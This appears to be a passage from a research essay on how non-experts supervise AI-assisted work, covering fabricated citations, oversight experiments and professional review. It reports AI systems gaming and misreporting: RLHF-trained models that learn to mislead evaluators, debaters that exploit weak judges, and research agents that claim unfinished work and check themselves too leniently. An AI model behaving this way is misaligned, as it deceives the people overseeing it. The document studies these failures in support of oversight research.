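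American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 by October 2026. But total cases worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. People may also be checking more, or courts may not yet have ruled on some recent filings.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90 percent of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. A lawyer in a small office may have no colleague or assistant to check citations, just as ChatGPT users in small workplaces may have no specialist to ask. But Pfefferkorn did not compare this figure with small practices' share of all court filings, so it does not show that their error rate is higher.

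The tools behind these cases included Grammarly and ProWritingAid, which many people use for proofreading, so some false material may have entered during editing, a more peripheral task than research. However, only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries in Vaquill's count name the tool, and knowing the tool doesn't establish what the lawyer asked it to do. The database therefore cannot show whether lawyers supervise AI less well on peripheral work.

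The total is also not a measure of how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in about 41,000. But nobody knows how many of the 40 million involved AI, and most filings never receive a systematic citation check. According to Above the Law, lawyers' misquotations almost never led to sanctions before AI, so some recent entries may be an old kind of mistake that courts now scrutinize more closely.

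### Invented references in scientific papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often such errors occur in scientific papers. The researchers checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Some real references always fail to match because of formatting problems or missing records, so the researchers treated only the rise in the unmatched share above its level before ChatGPT as references invented by AI.

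| Collection | Estimated share of references invented by AI, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (preprints in mathematics, physics and computing) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (published journal articles) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted some references from AI without looking them up.

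A reference list is usually peripheral to the research it supports, although knowing the literature is core scientific work. Looking up a title takes little expertise, so inattention probably explains many of these errors. Experience may matter too. In the four collections, last authors on affected papers had published 27 to 73 percent fewer earlier papers than last authors on similar papers. Zhao and colleagues point out that less-published authors know less of the literature and that newer researchers tend to use AI more. The study cannot separate weaker checking from heavier use.

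Later reviewers removed few of the invented references. An estimated 79 percent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that peer reviewers, editors and the authors themselves had left in 85 percent of the invented references. These experts were presumably concentrating on the science, as Anthropic's lawyers had concentrated on what the statistics article said.

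### Similar errors before AI

Scientists overlooked errors in peripheral work long before they could delegate it to AI. Microsoft Excel, for instance, used to change the gene name SEPT2 into the date 2 September when someone opened or pasted a list of genes. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported such errors in the spreadsheets accompanying about 20 percent of 3,597 genomics papers. A follow-up, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), found them in 31 percent of 11,117 papers, even though the problem was by then well known.

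A biologist would recognise a date in a column of genes, so this was mainly an attention gap. Many of the errors probably did little harm, because they affected a few names in supplementary files. In 2020, the committee that names human genes changed the names most prone to this error. For example, SEPT2 became SEPTIN2, which prevents the error even if a biologist never checks the spreadsheet.

A more damaging error affected Geoffrey Chang, a biologist at the Scripps Research Institute who worked out the structures of proteins. *A Scientist's Nightmare* (Miller, 2006) reports that a program Chang's lab had inherited from another lab swapped two columns of data, which inverted the map the researchers used to build their protein models. They published the first affected structure in 2001, and the error came to light only in 2006, when Swiss researchers published a conflicting structure of a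 related protein. Chang's group retracted five papers.

As with the biologist's reversed comparison, the program ran normally and produced a believable result that was backwards. No AI was involved, and the laboratory and its peer reviewers, despite their expertise, missed the mistake for five years. To know whether AI has made supervision worse, researchers would have to compare the error rates in AI-assisted work with rates like these, not with perfect work.

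### What case reports leave out

Case reports include only errors that someone found and made public. Opponents in a lawsuit have a reason to look for mistakes, but even they miss some. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a case in which opposing lawyers learned of fabricated citations only after the court raised them. Another court warned that such errors could remain undetected and affect a case's outcome.

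Errors that the overseer catches are also missing from case reports, because careful checking rarely becomes news. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist describes guiding Claude through more than 110 drafts of a theoretical paper and says that judging its accuracy required expertise in the field. In *What My Thirty-Year-Old Algorithm Taught an AI*, the cosmologist Jaffe had Claude write code along with many tests to make sure the results could be trusted.

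The public cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. A stranger can check whether a reference exists years after publication, and a computer can search millions of papers for invented ones. Dates in a list of genes are just as easy to detect. If the biologist published her reversed chart, a reader could find the mistake only with her data and script, and the skill to examine them. The prominence of false citations is therefore weak evidence that professionals make more mistakes with references than with analysis.

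This bias could hide the failures expected from the competence gap. Most of the cases above involve something the overseer could have looked up, but that may be because outsiders could look it up too, and so found the error. To count errors that can't be found this way, specialists would have to redo a random sample of finished analyses, including those nobody had reason to doubt.

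## Tests and AI reviewers as substitutes for the missing expert

Specialists can't redo every script an agent writes, so a biologist often has to rely on checks that don't require reading the code. She can run tests based on what she knows about cells, or get help from another AI system.

### Tests from the overseer's own field

Laboratory scientists often test methods they don't fully understand. They run a positive control, which should produce a known result, and a negative control, which should produce nothing. In *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, Tang (2026) advises them to test AI-written code the same way.

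Tang, a director of bioinformatics, had Claude Code write a script to highlight certain genes on a chart. The script ran without errors but used the database identifier for the wrong gene. Tang found the mistake by checking the identifiers and by using knowledge of the biology, rather than of the code, to notice that a gene that should have been highly active was in the wrong place on the chart.

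Some controls work in almost any study of gene activity. In samples from women, activity should be close to zero for Y-chromosome genes such as RPS4Y1 and DDX3Y, and high for XIST, which is normally active only in cells with more than one X chromosome. Tang also suggests giving the script nonsense, such as an empty file, and comparing its results with those of an established tool. The last column of this table follows from how each test works.

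| Test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Y-chromosome genes and XIST | Male and female samples swapped, or gene names attached to the wrong rows | Two female samples swapped, or drug and vehicle reversed |
| A gene that the drug is known to raise | Drug and vehicle reversed | No correction for processing dates |
| Empty file or misspelled gene names | A script that returns a tidy table from bad data | The wrong analysis of good data |
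| An established tool | A mistake in the agent's own calculation | A wrong setting that both tools share |

The biologist's reversed comparison could pass three of these four tests. Comparing tools might not reveal the error because another R package could use the same alphabetical baseline.

She could catch more errors by making a dataset with a known answer. For example, she could take six vehicle samples, label three of them "drug", and multiply the counts of 50 active genes by four in those three. A sound script should report mostly those genes and show them as raised. A script with the wrong baseline would show them as lowered, and one that finds differences too easily would report many other genes. But like the test on an old dataset in the theory section, this test could fail to reveal a missing correction for processing dates.

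Tang describes useful habits but does not measure how many errors they catch. He also thinks people still need some programming and statistics to judge whether a result is correct. In *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, Auslander (2026) similarly warns that laboratory biologists and clinicians with little computational training now use advanced methods whose wrong results can look reasonable. Asking the agent to choose the tests doesn't remove this problem, because the agent may miss the same thing twice, as it did when novices asked it to review its own circular model.

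### Non-experts supervising with AI help

To test a method of scalable oversight, researchers need a task that the supervisors can't do well but that someone else can grade. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. It works as follows:

1. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI, using any method except help from experts.
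2. They stop when they believe the work is good enough.
3. Experts grade the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from many fields, and the other used questions on 5,000-word stories that participants had five minutes to read.

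| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. They found ways to check it without knowing the subject. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the AI contradicted itself. In the reading task, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the story. A lawyer could check an AI's summary of a contract the same way.

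But participants still got about a quarter of the exam questions wrong. The AI raised their average confidence from 54 to 80 percent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. Bowman and colleagues report that people sometimes accepted confident false claims because they knew too little to challenge them.

The experiment was also easier than real supervision. Participants chose from four options that included the right answer, and they learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which methods worked. The biologist has neither the options nor the feedback. Only four people's results counted in each task, because the researchers excluded one participant per task who did very well without AI.

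*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a situation closer to the biologist's, in which non-experts direct an AI that writes software. It points out that reviewing a large program takes substantial expertise, and that flaws in the code can distract a reviewer from whether the program does what the user wanted. The biologist is well placed to judge whether the program does what she wanted, if someone explains the agent's technical choices in terms she understands.

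### Critiques and debate

An AI system can help a supervisor by writing a critique of the work. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), experiments published in 2022 and 2024 found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code. The critics also invented problems. A programmer can dismiss a false criticism by reading the line in question, but a biologist who can't read the code has to decide whether to trust the criticism.

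Debate presents the professional with arguments on both sides. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, and that a lie will be harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. A 2023 experiment was more successful, but the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In a 2024 experiment with AI judges, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

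*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also notes that most positive findings come from experiments that withhold the source material from the judge. A debater can then help just by quoting the right passage. The biologist has the whole script but has trouble understanding it, so these findings may not apply to her.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments are closer to her situation because the researchers did not hide a text from the judge. They recruited 507 people and asked them about 10 scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments by AI systems, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

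Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate. It did not improve in a comparison group (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after), where participants could question a single AI that argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong. An agent that explains and defends its own script is more like that single AI than like a debate.

Judges who read a debate still did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident voters raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Answers given with at least 75 percent confidence were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all answers.

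Debate also requires someone to identify the disputed question. If one AI argues that the script has the wrong baseline and another denies it, the biologist may well work out who is right. But if neither mentions the baseline, they may debate something that doesn't matter.

Training could make debate more useful. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI systems trained through debate were less prone to exploit flaws in the scoring than those given ordinary training on AI feedback. In another experiment, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of oversight in four games, including debate. Debate worked best, but all four became less successful as the supervised AI grew stronger.

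### Training on approval from people who cannot judge

Many AI models learn partly from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then favours outputs with high predicted ratings. This can teach an AI to produce outputs that look right but are wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with 10 minutes per program, and could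 run their own tests.

The researchers used two rewards for the story models. One imitated the judgments of people who had rated answers to similar questions without a time limit. The other came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two AI answers and pick the better one. The researchers had too few human ratings for programs, so they based the reward for programs on passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote themselves.

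| Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of story answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Public votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained story models selected or invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed people's simple tests. In one example, it passed every test the evaluator had written but only 27 percent of the full set. The earlier version passed 58 percent of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

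These evaluators were not careless. They used all the time allowed for the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. They also had relevant skills. The problem could be worse for people without those skills, but Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were short.

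Applying these results to peripheral work is an inference. In the invented example from the theory section, the biologist catches only 10 percent of the errors in the AI's scripts, so she would approve 90 percent of the faulty ones. An AI trained only on her approval would usually get the same reward for a faulty script as for a sound one. Training would discourage crashes and other failures she can see but do little to discourage a reversed baseline.

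The remaining errors would then be the ones users are worst at noticing. Users who saw fewer crashes might also inspect the work less. Both changes would weaken supervision, even as the approval rates in the company's records rose.

This would not happen automatically. A company might not train on users' approvals, or might combine them with expert ratings and thorough tests. Some of the users giving ratings would also be bioinformaticians, who can judge the scripts. Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct according to the full answer key or test set, and those models misled people far less often. The risk is greatest where approval is easy to collect and few of the people giving it understand the task.

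### AI reviewers and their false alarms

Another AI system can also review the work and tell the overseer only what it finds. Mathematicians have had considerable success with this. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by one of the researchers, describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. The model reported major errors in about 6 percent of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5 percent of 137 papers from the following two months.

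Some authors may have started running AI checks before posting, which would explain the drop. But AI may also have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write, according to the article. If so, some of the apparent improvement reflects weaker checking.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own research areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own. All five were real, and he had the expertise to verify each one. False alarms were evidently not a problem, but the result doesn't show how many errors the AI missed.

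An AI reviewer's findings are more open to dispute in fields where mistakes are harder to prove, as happened in astrophysics in November 2026. A widely shared analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. According to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), the analysis covered 50,000 papers, but most received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, an average of more than one major error per paper.

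Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims. The first concerned a paper's statement that its galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on one calibration method that astronomers generally avoid using alone.

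Durrett concludes that the project ended up using human time to correct the AI's errors. Torrey's review shows that someone without his training could have mistaken the AI's objection for a discovery. Because he chose papers he already knew, the review does not establish how many of the 872 claims are wrong.

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 scripts are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 80 percent of the faulty scripts and 20 percent of the sound ones. It flags 40 faulty scripts and 190 sound ones, so only about one warning in six is right. A bioinformatician could sort through the 230 warnings, but the biologist would have to ignore some without knowing whether they were right, or risk making needless changes to a sound script.

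An AI reviewer can find a real mistake and still propose a wrong correction. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published papers about AI, and the checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8 percent of the mistakes it identified. A person who accepted every fix without understanding it would sometimes replace one error with another.

Answer keys can cause false alarms too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined AI answers to benchmark questions. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of a grading mistake, a wrong reference answer or an unclear question. After the experts corrected or removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. An organisation that measures an AI reviewer against a faulty key could therefore choose the wrong reviewer.

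### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A second AI reviewer is most useful when it catches errors that the first system missed. In the invented example from the theory section, 4.5 percent of the biologist's scripts contain an error that she misses. A reviewer that caught 60 percent of these errors would reduce the figure to 1.8 percent. If it shared most of the first system's blind spots and caught only 20 percent, the figure would still be 3.6 percent.

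Carro and colleagues found some evidence that variety among AI judges helps. They gave panels of seven judges conflicting beliefs about a topic and had them discuss a debate. During the discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels that mixed models, but did not improve in panels of copies of one model (50.9 percent before and 48.1 percent after). In the uniform panels, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when the minority was right. The mixed panels also differed in the personas the researchers assigned, so the choice of models may not explain the whole effect.

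A different model can still be a poor reviewer. When the models were assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from about 85 to 90 percent after it read debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A biologist who asks a weaker model to check a stronger one may be worse off than with no review, even if the weaker model's opinion is independent.

The work under review can also mislead the reviewer. Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Science News, 2026) reports this problem in tools for checking research. Training can make it worse, as with the debaters that learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. An agent rewarded for passing an AI review may learn what the reviewer overlooks, as Wen and colleagues' models did with human evaluators.

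### What a finished manuscript hides

Even a capable reviewer may miss errors if it sees only the final document. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions had nine AI agents each write one paper on each of 15 open scientific problems. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, had proposed the problems and said what a successful paper would need. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

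An AI judge examined each paper together with its code and the logs of its experiments. It found that 114 of the papers failed at least one test of integrity:

- In 90 papers, the text did not match the code.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
- In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done.

A paper could have more than one of these problems, and one failed item was enough to fail it. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed.

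The judge had to compare the paper with something outside it to find most of these problems. A reader who has only the manuscript can't tell whether the code does what the text describes, or whether an experiment took place. Lee, Kim and colleagues did not measure how many of the failures such a reader would miss, but the reader would often miss the first two kinds. The biologist is in the same position when she reads an agent's summary of its analysis, and opening the code would help her little.

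Agents were poor at finding these problems in their own work. The researchers read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked itself too leniently in 58. One agent planned a set of experiments but left four out of its schedule. It then wrote a checking program that took its list from the same schedule, and the program reported that all 41 experiments were complete. A check against the original plan would have revealed the gap without requiring any knowledge of the science.

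A second study, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run, which suggests that outright invention was not the main problem. The biologist's reversed chart is similar, because every number in it is real but means the opposite of what the label implies.

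Checking that a number appears somewhere in the files is a weak test, because it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Anthropic's lawyers made a similar mistake when they confirmed that a footnote led to a real and relevant article but missed that the footnote gave the wrong title.

The verdict also depends on which AI judges the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company and a different software setup. The new judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order as the original judge but passed twice as many papers. An organisation that requires an AI reviewer's approval could double its pass rate by changing reviewers, without changing the work.

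Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a more cautious checker that uses fixed rules instead of an AI model. It compares the words around each number with the labels in the agent's files, and approves the number only if both refer to the same result. People agreed with 78 of its 85 approvals. An AI model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct numbers, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

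The cautious checker approved only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were also correct, so treating every unapproved number as false would mean rejecting a lot of sound work. The unapproved numbers still need a reviewer who can trace them through the agent's files. Even an approved number can come from a badly designed experiment.

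## How organisations send specialised work to qualified reviewers

Judging whether an experiment was well designed usually takes someone who knows the method. Medical journals, software companies and licensed professions had to decide who could check specialised work long before AI agents wrote papers, and some have measured whether their arrangements help.

### Statistical reviewers at medical journals

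Medical journals usually send a paper to researchers in its field. A heart specialist can judge the medicine in a paper on heart disease, but the statistics may be as peripheral to the reviewer as they were to the authors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into reports of clinical trials and reviewers found three on average.

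Some journals add a statistician to their usual reviewers. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested this at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. They randomly assigned 129 manuscripts to the usual two clinical reviewers alone, or to the same reviewers with a statistician, a suggested checklist, or both. Two evaluators scored each manuscript from 36 to 180 before and after review, without being told which type of review it had received.

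Manuscripts gained 4.5 to 4.7 points when reviewed without a statistician and 9.1 to 11.3 points with one. The checklist made no clear difference. Adding a statistician contributed about 5.5 points, which is modest for papers that started at an average of 84.5, but it roughly doubled the improvement from review.

Statistical training may not explain all of this gain. Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that papers with a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, and any third reader might have helped. The largest gains were in the quantitative methods, the clarity of the results and the study design, as one would expect from a statistician, but organisation and style also improved. The team later added in *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations* that the evaluators had guessed the arrangement more often than expected by chance, and that losing 14 manuscripts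 may have biased the result.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined this trial with another by the same team and found a moderate benefit of 0.58 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98), but the data came from 105 manuscripts at one journal. The scores also measure how well a paper reports its work, so they can't be used to count the wrong analyses the statisticians stopped.

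Giving existing reviewers better instructions is easier than finding a statistician, but it seems to do less. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomised trials, with 421 manuscripts, in which journals asked their ordinary reviewers to check specific items. The papers reviewed this way reported their methods and results no better than the others. The reviewers' lack of expertise is unlikely to be the whole reason, because many reporting items, such as whether a paper states its planned sample size, take little expertise to check. The reviewers may not have followed the instructions, or the authors may not have acted on their comments.

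### Deciding when to call a statistician

Even leading journals often publish research without statistical review. Hardwicke and Goodman (2020), in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, received usable answers from 107 of the 364 journals they surveyed. Of these journals, 23 percent had a statistician review every research article, and 34 percent did so for at most a tenth of their articles. Statistical review is probably less common than this overall, since journals that value it were more likely to answer.

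A journal that sends only some papers to a statistician needs a way to choose them. *How to spot a statistical problem* (Greenwood and Freeman, 2015) explains that *BMC Medicine* asks its subject reviewers whether they can assess the statistics themselves. But a reviewer may know the methods common in their own field and still miss subtler problems, and so see no reason to ask for help. The biologist would have the same difficulty with a rule to call a bioinformatician whenever a script looks wrong, because the reversed comparison looks fine to her.

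Greenwood and Freeman would reverse the default, so that reviewers recommend a statistician unless they can confirm that the design, analysis, presentation and interpretation are sound. They give statisticians similar advice about specialist methods outside their experience. Under this rule, the biologist would send the script to someone else because she can't explain what it does. The rule still relies on people knowing the limits of their competence, and an overconfident reviewer may approve an analysis they don't understand.

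Finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects it. Hardwicke and Goodman describe an emergency medicine journal that published many errors its statistical reviewers had already flagged. No editor followed up on the reviewers' comments. Some comments never reached the authors, some authors ignored or disputed them, and others said they had fixed problems that were still there.

Among journals that regularly use statistical review, 72 percent always or usually show the statistician the revised paper. A bioinformatician who finds the reversed baseline should also see the corrected script, because coding agents sometimes report fixes they haven't made.

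### Owners and certified reviewers of code

Google requires three kinds of approval for almost every change to its code:

- Another engineer agrees that the code is understandable and does what its author claims.
- An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there.
- Someone with a company certification in the programming language, which Google calls "readability", confirms that the code follows the language's conventions.

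One reviewer usually gives all three. Authors who are owners and have the certification need only the first approval, from another engineer.

The rule matches reviewers to competence less closely than it seems. The certification covers style and ease of maintenance, while approval for correctness can come from any other engineer. Google says most authors choose a knowledgeable reviewer, but the rule doesn't require it. If the biologist worked at Google, her script could get all three approvals from people who knew the programming language well but had never compared gene activity between two groups.

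Some evidence links reviewers' expertise and familiarity with the code to better reviews. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites research by Porter and colleagues in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird found that a larger share of Microsoft reviewers' comments were useful when the reviewers had worked with the file before, though a useful comment need not identify a defect.

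Even qualified reviewers may spend little time on deep errors. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should take over inspection from people, cites studies in which review comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the code author's intentions. In those studies, review spread knowledge among colleagues more reliably than it found defects. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), only about 1 percent of review comments address security, and files with a history of defects often get less rigorous review than other files.

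These findings support giving a specialist reviewer a specific question. A bioinformatician asked to confirm the baseline and the correction for processing dates is more likely to look at them than one asked for general approval of the script.

### Rerunning research code

Scientists who code with AI rarely ask a colleague to check the result, and few universities have anything like Google's rule. CODECHECK, a scheme that Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen described in 2021, gives researchers an outside check on whether their code produces the results in their paper. It works as follows:

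1. The authors share their code and data, with a list of the figures, tables or other results that the code should produce.
2. A codechecker, who is not one of the authors, runs the code and may ask them for help.
3. The codechecker compares the results with the paper and publishes a certificate that records what they could reproduce.

This can reveal a missing file, a chart from an old version of the script, or a number the code doesn't produce. It could have exposed some of the problems in the AI-written papers described in the previous section, where reported numbers contradicted the agents' records. The codechecker needs to be able to run the code but doesn't need to know the science, so more people can do the job.

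Codecheckers do not judge whether the analysis is correct. The biologist's reversed chart would pass, because the same script would produce the same chart on another computer. The check would still help an expert who examined the analysis later, since working code and data would be available. Some studies are hard to check this way because the computation takes days or the data include confidential patient records.

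### Responsibility and competence in professional rules

Some professional rules determine who is responsible for a piece of work, while others restrict who may approve it. The authorship standards of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) are mainly about responsibility. Authors must be accountable for their own contributions and able to identify which co-authors are responsible for other parts. In a large team, this helps direct a question about the statistics to the right person. But if the biologist is the only author who dealt with the script, the question goes to her even if she can't answer it.

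Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies a similar principle to AI that carries out research. Pennock says scientists should oversee the agents carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing professional duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must review AI output, and the amount of review required depends on the tool and the task. This works well for citations, since any lawyer can look up a case, but it is less helpful if the AI has built a spreadsheet of a client's losses and the lawyer can't follow the formulas. Lawyers also have a general duty of competence, which may require them to study a subject or get help from someone who knows it.

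Engineering rules restrict signatures more directly. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers from signing plans on subjects in which they lack competence. An engineer may take responsibility for a whole project only if each technical part is signed by the qualified engineers who prepared it. Under a similar rule in biology, the biologist could take responsibility for the whole paper, but someone competent in the analysis would have to sign for the script.

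The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Commission's *Article 14* page adds that providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override them, and remain aware of automation bias. This awareness may not help much, since instructions did not prevent automation bias in the older research on automated systems.

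These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply.

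Most peripheral work will probably remain outside these rules, because a script for a biology paper or a lawyer's reference list is not a high-risk use. The Act's broader duty on AI literacy covers ordinary workplace tools, but the European Union has weakened it. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Such training could make the biologist aware that agents make silent errors, but it would not teach her how to find them in R code.

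### Does liability make people seek help?

A signature establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but signing doesn't give that person any more knowledge of the work. In the theory section's invented example, the biologist gained little by inspecting every script instead of half of them, because she could recognise so few errors. A rule requiring her to sign each script might get her to read them all, but she would still recognise few of the errors.

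Organisations can also treat rules that require competence as paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations preparing for the AI Act often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to show competent oversight. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, proposes that overseers should have to demonstrate that they can override the system, which would be better evidence of competence than a job title. The article also argues that oversight becomes only a signature once the overseer can no longer do the work unaided. That goes too far, since people can sometimes test work they couldn't have done.

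Defenders of liability can reply that people who are liable for a mistake have a reason to find someone who can prevent it. The model in the theory section supports this. In its example, the biologist's own check of a script is worth up to half an hour of her time, while a review by a bioinformatician who would find and fix 70 percent of the errors is worth up to 1.75 hours. If liability doubled her loss from an undetected error, these values would rise to one hour and 3.5 hours. Liability therefore gives her more reason to get help than to keep reading code she doesn't understand.

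But she has to suspect that the scripts contain errors, so liability works better for people who know what they might be missing. If she judged by the one script in 200 in which she catches a mistake herself, she would value the bioinformatician's review at about 10 minutes, or 21 minutes after the loss doubled.

Evidence from real work is mixed. Some knowledge workers surveyed by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues checked more carefully when they knew a mistake could have serious consequences. But lawyers were already answerable for their court filings when they began using AI, and American rulings on their use of AI-invented material have still risen sharply since 2024. AI use also grew over that period, and no database counts the lawyers who asked for help and filed a correct document.

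### Delay, scarce specialists and assumed checks

Qualified review takes time, but the delay is often short. When Hardwicke and Goodman asked editors how much statistical review delayed their decisions, the answers split roughly evenly between no delay, less than a week, one to two weeks, and more than two weeks. At Google, a typical review takes about four hours, according to *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*. The certification process also costs money. In *Readability*, a former Google engineer who later became a mentor in the process estimates that one pointless early review and the unnecessary ones that followed cost the company $5,000 in lost productivity.

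*Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* describes finding qualified statistical reviewers as a common challenge for editors. In the survey, nine of the 36 journals that rarely used statistical review said they lacked the resources or access to reviewers. Just over half of the journals that regularly used statistical review paid their statisticians.

When only a few people can do a review, the work piles up on them. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's attempt to spread reviews more evenly. In an experiment with about 28,000 programmers, the company's recommendation software favoured reviewers with lighter workloads. Programmers chose these reviewers if they had reasonable expertise, but otherwise looked further down the list of recommendations for someone more experienced. An organisation can relieve its specialists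 only if other people are competent to take over.

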